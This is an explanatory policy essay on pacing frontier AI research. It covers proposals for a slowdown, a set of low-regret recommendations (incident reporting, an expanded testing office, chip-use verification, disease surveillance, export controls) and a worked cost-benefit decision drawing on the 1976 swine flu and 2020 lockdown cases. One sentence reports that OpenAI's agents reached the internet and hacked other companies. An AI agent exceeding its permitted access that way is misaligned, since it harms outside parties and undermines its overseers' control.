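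Delay would also harm people, and Amodei doesn't minimise this. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of one that became curable a few years later. But he argues that a year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. People could also keep using existing models during a slowdown. Many of the benefits of a new technology come from learning to use what already exists, though this wouldn't help patients whose treatment depends on a model that nobody has built yet.

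Critics also suspect that the leading companies want to protect themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's earlier call, in June, came days after the company reportedly filed for its share sale. The New Indian Express answers Trump's question about industries that ask for regulation by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. An antitrust waiver would make it easier for the companies to protect themselves, because companies allowed to agree on the pace of research might also agree on prices.

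Amodei accepts part of this criticism. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Those conditions would make a law less favorable to Anthropic, but a speed limit could still keep AI companies in their current ranking.

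Plan A does more about this, since open research would let dozens of companies catch up. A less drastic version would apply the limit only to training runs larger than a newcomer could afford. The leaders would then slow down while others caught up, and inspectors would have more companies to watch each year.

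## Measures worth taking even if research does not accelerate

A slowdown would be a large loss if the danger turned out to be small, and few governments want one. They could begin with low-regret measures, which are worth taking even if research does not accelerate. These measures also avoid much of a long-running dispute about how much evidence governments need before they act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a diverse group of policymakers and researchers who want compelling evidence of a risk before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

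On 6 August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published 23 measures worth taking even if AI research does not accelerate, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). METR had not yet published its estimate of Anthropic's speed, and the existing evidence conflicted. Fist and colleagues noted that Anthropic's tests suggested a faster trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up. They wanted to act anyway, partly because the possible harm is serious and partly because a frightened public might otherwise push politicians into crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

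### Five criteria and seven areas

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), a shorter version of the report, the authors set five criteria for any measure:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
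4. It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It does not create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The recommendations fall into seven areas.

| Area | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Require companies to report incidents |
| State capacity | 3 | Expand the government's AI testing office |
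| Risk management | 1 | Write guidelines for very fast progress |
| Verification | 6 | Build a data centre whose use outsiders can check |
| Resilience | 2 | Detect new diseases early |
| Competition with China | 7 | Close gaps in chip controls |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Draft risk guidelines with China |

None of these measures would slow AI research now. Fist and colleagues want the government to be ready to set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, defences or wider use of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

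### Reporting laws and an office to read the reports

Fist and colleagues want companies to voluntarily publish far more about what drives AI progress and how much research they delegate to AI. OpenAI (2026) says it plans to keep reporting its progress towards recursive self-improvement without a legal requirement, while protecting proprietary information. Voluntary publication costs taxpayers nothing, but it may fail the fourth criterion, because the companies that publish are probably the more cautious ones, and explaining how their research sped up would help less open rivals. Fist and colleagues reply that most leading companies in both countries already know the general science. They also argue that the public interest in figures about a single company outweighs commercial secrecy, though Anthropic evidently disagreed when it redacted METR's report.

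Reporting on risks, by contrast, would be compulsory under the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026. The bill could fill a gap in existing law because it covers internal models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Officials might then hear of a speed-up months before the public saw a new model. But the bill covers only models that have shown this ability "when unprompted". AI has accelerated Anthropic's work mainly by doing what the staff ask, so a company could claim it had nothing to report unless those two words were deleted.

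If research doesn't accelerate, reporting would still help the government respond to break-ins. According to Fist and colleagues, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had reached the internet and hacked other companies. Reporting would mainly take staff time at a few large companies. The fifth criterion, that a measure be hard to misuse, is harder to judge. Fist and colleagues also cite the FRONTIER Act, which would require confidential reports on internal use of models, but they decline to discuss the bill's much broader regulations, so they haven't shown that the whole bill would be hard to misuse.

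The government also needs staff who can understand the reports. Fist and colleagues propose giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. Some would work inside AI companies, and the office would have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. If a developer measured a threefold speed-up, CAISI could reanalyse the data without borrowing experts from the developer's rivals. If progress stayed slow, it would still test models for dangerous abilities and advise the agencies responsible for health, finance and computer security. *Our Priorities*, the policy platform of the advocacy group ARI, recommends strengthening CAISI as a general improvement to AI policy.

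CAISI already exists, so expanding it would not create a new regulator. But Fist and colleagues would let it evaluate companies' models, advise on export controls and subsidise computing power for companies' safety teams. An official who could both evaluate a company's models and subsidise its computing power could easily reward friends. Having another agency handle the subsidies would fit the fifth criterion better.

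### Guidelines written before anyone needs them

CAISI would also write guidelines for very rapid improvement, covering thresholds for unacceptable risk, how closely people should supervise automated research, and how companies should divide resources between capabilities and safety. If progress is fast, officials and managers would already have a plan to debate, though crossing a threshold would only lead them to consider moving resources. The thresholds would go unused if progress is slow, but the advice on monitoring AI agents would be useful immediately. Writing the guidelines would take some specialists' time and a public consultation.

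Even if the guidelines require few resources, they could still fail. Fist and colleagues give the example of a threshold set at an AI system that can efficiently break a major encryption method such as RSA, which protects much of the world's private communication. This ability is clearly dangerous, so the threshold meets the first criterion. But it would come very late, because by then anyone who stole the model could start reading other people's messages. Another of their examples, a threshold based on the pace of improvement, might give earlier warning but would also be triggered by fast research that harms nobody. It would also need a reliable measure of speed, which Anthropic struggled to find for its own threshold.

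### Checking how a rival uses its chips

By some optimistic measures, according to Fist and colleagues, barely 50 people in the world work on technology for verifying how other countries use their AI chips. One method is to rerun a small random sample of a data centre's jobs and compare the results, much as a tax inspector checks some of a company's receipts. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs and 100 of them break an agreement. If an inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 is

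1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the operator puts all the forbidden work into a single job, the chance that inspectors find it falls to 3%. Inspectors would therefore have to check large jobs more often, and they would need a complete list of jobs to choose from.

Fist and colleagues propose a contest to find weaknesses of this kind. Each team would get a small computing cluster and sign mock agreements, such as a promise to run existing models without training new ones. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without being caught, or that proved another team had cheated. Hardware would be the main expense. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. Philanthropists could pay for the prizes, and companies could lend chips.

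Verification tools might make a limit on automated research enforceable if progress is fast. They would help less if progress is slow, though companies could still use them to prove to each other that they were not training models on dangerous virology data. Verification meets the third criterion mainly because it costs little. It could fail the fifth if governments used the tools to monitor what their citizens do with AI, so the contest should also reward teams for finding privacy leaks.

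### Detecting new diseases

Fist and colleagues ask the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new diseases. The system would add metagenomic sequencing to existing testing of travellers, wastewater and patients. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal unfamiliar germs that ordinary tests were not designed to find. They also propose that the government stockpile respirators and keep factories ready to produce treatments.

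Faster AI research could leave less time to prepare for engineered diseases. Fist and Khan explain in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that developers can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have access to the model, but that proactive "patching" seems much harder in biology. An attacker mostly needs information and practical know-how, which AI may supply, while defenders need factories and laboratories. The risk is still uncertain, and Fist and colleagues concede that the measured benefit of AI to novices was not significant as of mid-2025.

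If AI progress is slow, the early-warning system would still look for natural epidemics, which is reason enough to consider it. It costs about 24 cents a year for each American, places no limits on AI developers and meets the package's criteria more easily than the other measures examined here. The same section of the report also recommends measures that it does not price, including respirators, advance purchases of antiviral drugs and incentives for cleaner air in buildings. The whole programme would cost far more than the early-warning system alone.

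### A longer lead over China

Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China in AI by about eight months. They propose stopping sales of powerful AI chips to China, acting against smuggling, and preventing Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. They estimate that American companies have about ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Tighter controls on chips and on the machines that make them could raise that ratio to well over 100, which they expect would add several months to the lead. If progress is fast, a longer lead could give American companies time for safety work.

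Chipmakers would lose their Chinese customers under the controls. Fist and colleagues argue that chips are scarce, so every chip sold to China is one fewer for American buyers. This keeps chipmakers' losses low while the boom lasts. If AI progress disappointed investors and chips became plentiful, losing Chinese sales would cost chipmakers much more. The controls are therefore likely to cost the most if progress is slow, which is when a low-regret measure should cost little. They may also make an agreement on pace harder to reach, an objection that also applies to Amodei's chip controls.

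Another objection, from a reader of Fist and Khan's essay, is that extending the American lead seems to require the fast research that the package is meant to make safer. The objection is weak against chip controls, because slowing a rival does not require faster research at home. It is stronger against two other recommendations, which would make it easier to build data centres and power lines in the United States. Fist and colleagues note that leading AI companies already use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve the public. The recommendations don't reserve the new capacity for safety research or customers, so companies could use much of it to automate research faster.

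### Which problems can wait for better AI

A cheap measure may still be a poor use of time if AI can soon do the same work better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers this possibility. It responds to the view that the only urgent task is to build superintelligent AI that does what its developers intend, because such an AI could then solve every other problem.

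Some work can wait. If AI is about to transform the search for new medicines, extra money for searching without it will help only until it arrives, and its discoveries will soon far exceed the earlier ones. But some problems arise before AI can solve them. For example, a group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a government. Superintelligence would not fix this later if the same group controlled it.

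In other cases, the chance to act passes before the problem arrives. Countries set precedents that last for decades, and treaties take years to negotiate. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner has little reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. If, for illustration, the value of a share rises with its square root, the guaranteed share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth only 0.2.

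This opportunity may start to disappear before the race ends. On the same assumption, a country with an 80% chance of winning values the gamble at 0.8 and an equal split at √0.5, or 0.71, so it would refuse to share equally. It would still accept a guaranteed 80% share, which it values at 0.89. Extending the American lead could therefore reduce what the United States is willing to offer, even if it makes China more eager for a deal.

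The same test applies to the 23 recommendations. One project, the "Great Refactor", would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents some common security flaws. Later models could do this more cheaply. If the cost halved every six months, waiting two years would cut it by 94%. But attackers get better models too. In August, Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to have models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. It makes sense to translate the most exposed code now and leave the rest for cheaper models.

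The early-warning system for diseases can't be put off the way a software project can. A future AI might analyse sewage samples very well, but it can't analyse samples from 2027 that nobody collected. The CDC also needs time to train staff, equip laboratories and make arrangements with airports. Work of this kind should start first, even if a software project looks like better value today.

### What a cheap list leaves out

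The third criterion is how much we lose by taking a measure when the danger is small. A pause in AI research will almost always fail this criterion, however much good it would do when the danger is large. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants a pause as soon as possible. He was criticising Amodei's proposals, but his argument also applies here. If he is right, the government could carry out all 23 recommendations and still face most of the danger.

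The recommendations also do little to make AI itself safer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes progress in safety from the ability to judge risk and the ability to restrain development when necessary. CAISI and the reporting laws would mainly help in judging risk, and verification would make restraint easier. The recommendations offer safety research possible subsidies and some guidance. Fist and colleagues can reply that these measures prepare for stronger action rather than replace it, and that their preferred form of pacing would be impossible without this preparation. Lifland's long slowdown would also need verification. But a legislature that has passed several cheap measures may feel it has dealt with AI, and so find it easier to postpone an expensive one.

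Small costs also add up. CAISI and the early-warning system would together cost $164 million a year. Fist and colleagues also want the government to build a highly secure data centre for sensitive models, at $37–50 million for a trial version or $277–345 million for a full one. With the full version, the three items would cost up to $509 million in the first year, and most of the other recommendations have no cost estimate. Small risks add up too. If each of the 23 recommendations had an independent 3% chance of backfiring badly, there would be a 50% chance that at least one did.

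Congress's attention is probably scarcer than money. Eight recommendations call for Congress to act, and the text cites more than a dozen bills, about half of them on electricity and permits. Six recommendations specifically assign work to CAISI, and all six will be harder to carry out if Congress doesn't expand the office. Wiblin thinks that stronger export controls and better protection against theft of model weights could win large majorities in both parties, and possibly whistleblower protection and incident reporting too. But the most popular measures may not be the ones people would regret least if research does not accelerate, and export controls may take time that Congress could have spent on CAISI.

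A long list also groups together measures with very different timescales. New power transmission projects take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. If AI can replace human researchers in 2027 or 2028, a line begun now will be finished far too late to affect the outcome. Faster permitting is therefore weak preparation for fast progress, though it may be good policy if progress is slow.

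The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience even though they don't expect an intelligence explosion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They favour openness about risks, more expertise in government and defences that work whether or not an attacker uses AI. They are much more sceptical of attempts to restrict who can have powerful AI, so they disagree with parts of the plan for competing with China. Their support is good evidence that resilience measures are worth taking if progress is slow, but it provides little evidence about whether those measures would be enough if progress is fast.

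People who agree on the measures may still disagree about the schedule. Operation Patchlight, another of the cybersecurity projects that Fist and colleagues recommend, would spend three years using AI to find and repair flaws in open-source code. Someone who expects change over decades can accept that pace, but someone who expects research to keep accelerating would want the most important code repaired within months. The government would then pay more for engineers and computing power, and hurried repairs might break software that people depend on.

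## A worked decision on whether to slow down on uncertain evidence

Governments can take low-regret measures while people still argue about the evidence. Slowing frontier training is harder to justify because it is expensive even if the alarm is false. Suppose an outside evaluator reports that research at a leading developer is moving at 2x, and a government must decide whether to make frontier developers slow their training for six months. The calculation below shows how it could decide. Its probabilities and dollar figures are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

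### From a report to a probability

Suppose that before the report, officials thought there was a 20% chance of a real acceleration. They also think an evaluator would report 2x in 60% of cases where the acceleration was real and in 20% of cases where it was not. Out of 100 cases, 20 would involve a real acceleration, and 12 of those would lead to a report of 2x. Of the 80 cases without a real acceleration, 16 would also lead to that report. So 12 of the 28 reports, or 43%, would be correct.

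Officials who started at 5% would reach only 14%, and those who started at 50% would reach 75%. Officials could strengthen the report by ruling out other explanations. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several for an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow start, or it may have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which brings progress forward but can't continue at the same rate. If officials could rule out enough of these explanations to cut false reports from 20% of cases to 6%, the report would be ten times as likely with a real acceleration as without one, and the probability of a real acceleration would rise to 71%.

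A real acceleration may not be dangerous. METR judged the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models to be low, even though it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold. Suppose half of all real accelerations would be dangerous if nobody slowed them down. The probability of a dangerous acceleration is then half of 43%, or about 21%.

### The break-even rule

A slowdown is worth its cost if

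*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Here *p* is the probability of dangerous acceleration, *L* is the loss it would cause, *r* is the share of that loss a slowdown would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the slowdown, including delayed products and medical research. Suppose the loss is $10 trillion, the slowdown would prevent 10% of it, and the cost is $150 billion. With *p* at 0.214, the expected benefit is 0.214 × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or $214 billion. The government should slow training down, for an expected net gain of $64 billion.

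That is a narrow margin, given how uncertain the inputs are. Mengesha recommends robust decision making, which tests a policy against many plausible futures instead of relying on one disputed forecast. A small version gives each of the four inputs a low, middle and high value, for 81 combinations. The slowdown is worthwhile in 38 of them. The next table shows how often it is worthwhile when one input stays at its low or high value and the other three vary.

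| Input | Low value | Slowdown worth its cost | High value | Slowdown worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of dangerous acceleration | 7% | 10 of 27 | 38% | 14 of 27 |
| Share of the loss averted | 1% | 5 of 27 | 30% | 19 of 27 |
| Loss | $1 trillion | 2 of 27 | $100 trillion | 23 of 27 |
| Cost of the slowdown | $50 billion | 17 of 27 | $500 billion | 8 of 27 |

The counts show that the size of the loss usually decides the answer, because people disagree about it by a factor of 100 and about the probability by a factor of only about five. Two officials who agree about METR's estimate could still reach opposite decisions if one imagines a wave of cyberattacks and the other a permanent loss of control. The counts are not probabilities, since some combinations are more likely than others.

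The share averted has the second-largest effect, and people can change it, unlike the size of the loss. If developers do no extra safety work during the six months, the slowdown may only postpone the same disaster. The share also falls if rivals outside the slowdown carry on. A government should therefore decide how the six months will be used before it orders the slowdown.

A developer that applies the rule to its own interests will slow down less often, because it pays the cost of slowing down while most of the loss from a catastrophe falls on other people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, observe that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Suppose slowing down would cost a developer $50 billion, and the most it can lose in a catastrophe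 is its own value of $1 trillion, roughly the valuation Anthropic sought in its share sale. The developer's expected benefit from slowing down is only $21 billion, less than the cost, so it keeps training even when the same evidence would lead a government to stop it.

### When waiting is worth it

At a probability of 21%, the slowdown would prove unnecessary about four times out of five, so officials will want better evidence first. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Rules that apply only above a set amount of training compute may be an example of acting too early, because developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when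 it answers.

Waiting makes sense only if better evidence arrives while a slowdown can still work. Suppose a slowdown would come too late once models had made as much further progress as they used to make in eight months. At twice the earlier pace, that takes four months, so a second assessment that took 12 weeks from the start of work to publication, as METR's did, would arrive in time. The late start reduces the share averted from 10% to 8%. If the assessment settles the question, officials have a 21.4% chance of learning that the danger is real and slowing training down, for a net gain of $650 billion. Otherwise they spend nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.214 × $650 billion, or $139 billion, more than twice the $64 billion from slowing down at once.

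Now suppose the slowdown would come too late after only four months of progress at the earlier pace. At twice that pace, the deadline is two months away, and the assessment arrives almost a month after it. Waiting for the assessment then has no value, so officials should act immediately on the evidence they have, even though it is no better than before.

They should also act immediately if the second assessment would be no clearer than the first. In the example with the later deadline, they would face the same decision after 12 weeks, but the slowdown would be less effective and its net gain would be only $21 billion. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, so the second assessment could easily be no clearer.

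A short wait for a particular document is easier to defend. ETV Bharat reports that on the day METR published its report, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. If research is moving at twice its earlier pace, a three-week wait allows as much progress as six weeks did before. That would be reasonable for officials who had four months, provided the analysis could change their decision about whether to slow training down.

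### Cheaper steps that keep the choice open

Between waiting and a full slowdown, officials can also hold back only the largest training runs while the second assessment takes place. Suppose this costs $20 billion and keeps a later slowdown fully effective. The three choices then have these expected values.

| Choice | Assessment arrives in time | Assessment would arrive too late |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down at once | $64 billion | $64 billion |
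| Wait, then decide | $139 billion | $0 |
| Hold the largest runs, then decide | $162 billion | $162 billion |

The hold is the best choice in both cases because it postpones the deadline. But if developers made so much progress with smaller runs that a later slowdown would avert only 5% of the loss, the hold would be worth $55 billion, and slowing down at once would be better.

Bengio and colleagues describe two other graded responses. If-then commitments, such as those attached to the companies' own thresholds, delay an expensive safeguard until a model makes it necessary. A staged release gives a few users access to a model before everyone else, which leaves the developer more options if something goes wrong. It would do little about a model that speeds up research inside the company, since the danger exists before any customer has access.

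Other steps cost little and mainly provide information. Waiting alone will not give policymakers the data that developers keep to themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises what AI researchers from many countries agree on, calls on policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence. If regular reports let officials identify dangerous acceleration 12 weeks sooner, they could act on the better evidence while a slowdown would still have its full effect. That would be worth about $182 billion, compared with $139 billion if they had to wait for the assessment.

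### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In February 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a strain of influenza similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests indicated that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits, but health officials found no cases in the surrounding communities. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider account of what followed. Sencer was director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population, so he had a personal interest in defending the decision.

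The government had to decide quickly whether to make a vaccine. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. They usually slaughtered the roosters at that point, and if they did, they could not resume production for several months. The memo proposing the programme argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One member of the government's advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine but store it.

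The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. In December, officials stopped the vaccinations because more recipients than expected seemed to be developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives the excess as about ten cases per million vaccinations, which implies about 450 cases. It also reports that 3–10% of people with the disorder die, so the vaccine may have caused 14 to 45 deaths.

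The break-even rule supports making the vaccine. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. Even at a 2% chance of a pandemic, vaccination would have saved 500 lives in expectation, at about $274,000 each. The pandemic never came, but that doesn't make this a bad decision, just as buying fire insurance isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down.

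Vaccinating people before the virus had spread any further was more debatable. The government could have stored the vaccine and used it only after a second outbreak. If this would have prevented 90% as many deaths as vaccinating immediately, storage would have been better when the chance of a pandemic was below about 2%. If it would have prevented only half as many, storage would have been better only below about 0.4%. Officials feared that the disease would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. They also had reason not to rely on a quiet summer, because in 1918 several months had passed between an early outbreak and the main wave.

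A government can make vaccine doses now and decide later whether to use them, but AI developers have no close equivalent, because a slowdown starts to cost money on the first day. Officials in 1976 could also use earlier pandemics to estimate the probability and the loss, and public laboratories had samples of the virus. There has been no earlier intelligence explosion to learn from, and private companies hold most of the evidence.

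### England's lockdown in March 2020

The UK government made the opposite mistake with COVID-19. On 16 March 2020 it advised people to keep their distance, and on 23 March it imposed a lockdown. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) models the epidemic to estimate what would have happened in England if the lockdown had begun on a different date.

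| Start of the lockdown | Deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| 23 March | 48,600 | Not applicable |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

A week's delay therefore led to about 23,000 deaths, and another week would have led to a further 84,000. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* also gives the 23,000 figure and describes the response as "too little, too late".

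Acting earlier might even have shortened the lockdown. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a separate modelling study, found that introducing measures a week earlier could have cut the full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Suppose an unnecessary lockdown would have lasted 21 days before officials realised their mistake. Locking down early would then have reduced the expected number of days in lockdown if the chance of a serious epidemic was above 38%, even before counting lives saved. The break-even rule treats the cost of a lockdown as fixed, so it can understate the case for acting early on a problem that grows.

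Waiting also became less valuable over time. In February, better information could have improved the decision, but the UK had little testing capacity and poor surveillance, so officials learned less than they could have. The inquiry called February "a lost month", according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). By 13 March it was clear that cases were several times higher than previously estimated, and there was much less left to learn that could justify waiting another ten days.

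This comparison with AI has weaknesses too. Epidemiologists know a good deal about how infections multiply, but nobody knows whether faster AI research will keep accelerating. The lockdown also made the epidemic shrink. Knock and colleagues estimate that each infected person passed the virus to 2.8 others at the start and 0.68 in the middle of the lockdown. By contrast, a training slowdown leaves existing models as capable as before. One complication does apply to both. An earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came earlier, just as companies could make a sudden leap after a slowdown if they had kept buying chips.

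### How a false alarm affects the next one

Four days after officials stopped the swine flu vaccinations, an opinion article in the New York Times called the programme a "fiasco". The next health secretary dismissed Sencer. Some people had already begun to suspect that the government was trying to promote the programme, after deaths among Americans who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. Those deaths turned out to have nothing to do with influenza. *Vaccine Hesitancy* still includes the episode in its history of the subject.

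Mengesha warns that false alarms weaken the credibility of safety thresholds and create pressure to relax them. The break-even rule can include this loss. Suppose a false alarm makes governments 20 percentage points less likely to respond to a later, genuine alarm, and there is a 30% chance that a genuine one will come. If responding to it would bring a net gain of $850 billion, the lost credibility costs 0.2 × 0.3 × $850 billion, or $51 billion. The present alarm has a 79% chance of being false, so the expected cost is about $40 billion. This raises the total cost of the slowdown from $150 billion to $190 billion, still less than the expected benefit of $214 billion. If the false alarm made governments 40 points less likely to respond, the total would be $230 billion, and the slowdown would no longer be worthwhile.

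The 20 points are a guess, but governments can influence the real number. Sencer and Millar regret that President Ford announced the vaccinations himself and let photographers record his own injection, because this made a medical programme look political and made it harder to stop. They would have preferred scientists to give regular briefings and explain what they did not know. Officials who announce a slowdown could publish their estimate of 21% and say on the first day that the danger probably does not exist. Critics would then find it harder to present a false alarm as proof of incompetence.

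A government that may order a training slowdown should decide beforehand whether it will compensate developers, to avoid arguing about it during an emergency. In January 1976, before the outbreak, the CDC proposed a law to compensate people harmed by recommended vaccines. A staff member in the Surgeon General's office returned it with the note "This is not a problem." Later that year, the manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, and the public took this as a sign that the vaccine was unsafe.

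With AI, people may never learn whether an alarm was false. If a six-month slowdown prevents a catastrophe, the public will see only the delay, just as it would if the danger had never existed. Even a correct decision could therefore do some of the same damage to a government's credibility as a false alarm. Responding late also damages credibility, as the UK inquiry's verdict shows, so a government can't protect its reputation by doing nothing.

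### When an enormous loss seems to justify anything

Some people think the loss could include human extinction. If they value this at $10,000 trillion, a slowdown that averts 10% of it is worth $150 billion even if the probability is only 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. With a larger loss, a smaller probability would be enough. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who promises an enormous reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. The victim can't be certain that the mugger is lying, so a large enough promise outweighs any doubt. Critics can reasonably object that this way of deciding would let anyone with a frightening story justify any measure.

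This objection has little force against the slowdown in the example, because a probability of 21% is not small. With the other inputs unchanged, the slowdown is worth its cost if the loss exceeds about $7 trillion, so the case for it doesn't require putting a dollar value on extinction. A critic could still dispute the evidence and argue that 21% is far too high.

A large loss also magnifies any harm the slowdown does. Suppose a slowdown has a 60% chance of averting 10% of the loss and a 40% chance of adding 20% to it, perhaps because a less careful rival takes the lead. On average, the slowdown adds 2%, so the larger the loss, the stronger the case against slowing down. The size of the loss therefore can't justify a measure until somebody has shown that the measure probably reduces the danger on balance. This reply doesn't fully remove the problem, since a slowdown that averts even a tiny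 share of an enormous loss would still meet that standard.

Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. Nobody can tell a 0.015% chance of catastrophe from a 0.0015% chance, so an argument that depends on the difference is useless for setting policy. But a fixed cut-off might also exclude an unlikely but real danger. Governments could apply the cut-off only to expensive measures, and still spend modest amounts on reporting and inspections that might show whether the probability is higher than they thought. They could also require that an order to slow down expire after six months unless new evidence supports it, so that it could not stay in force indefinitely because of a frightening story.
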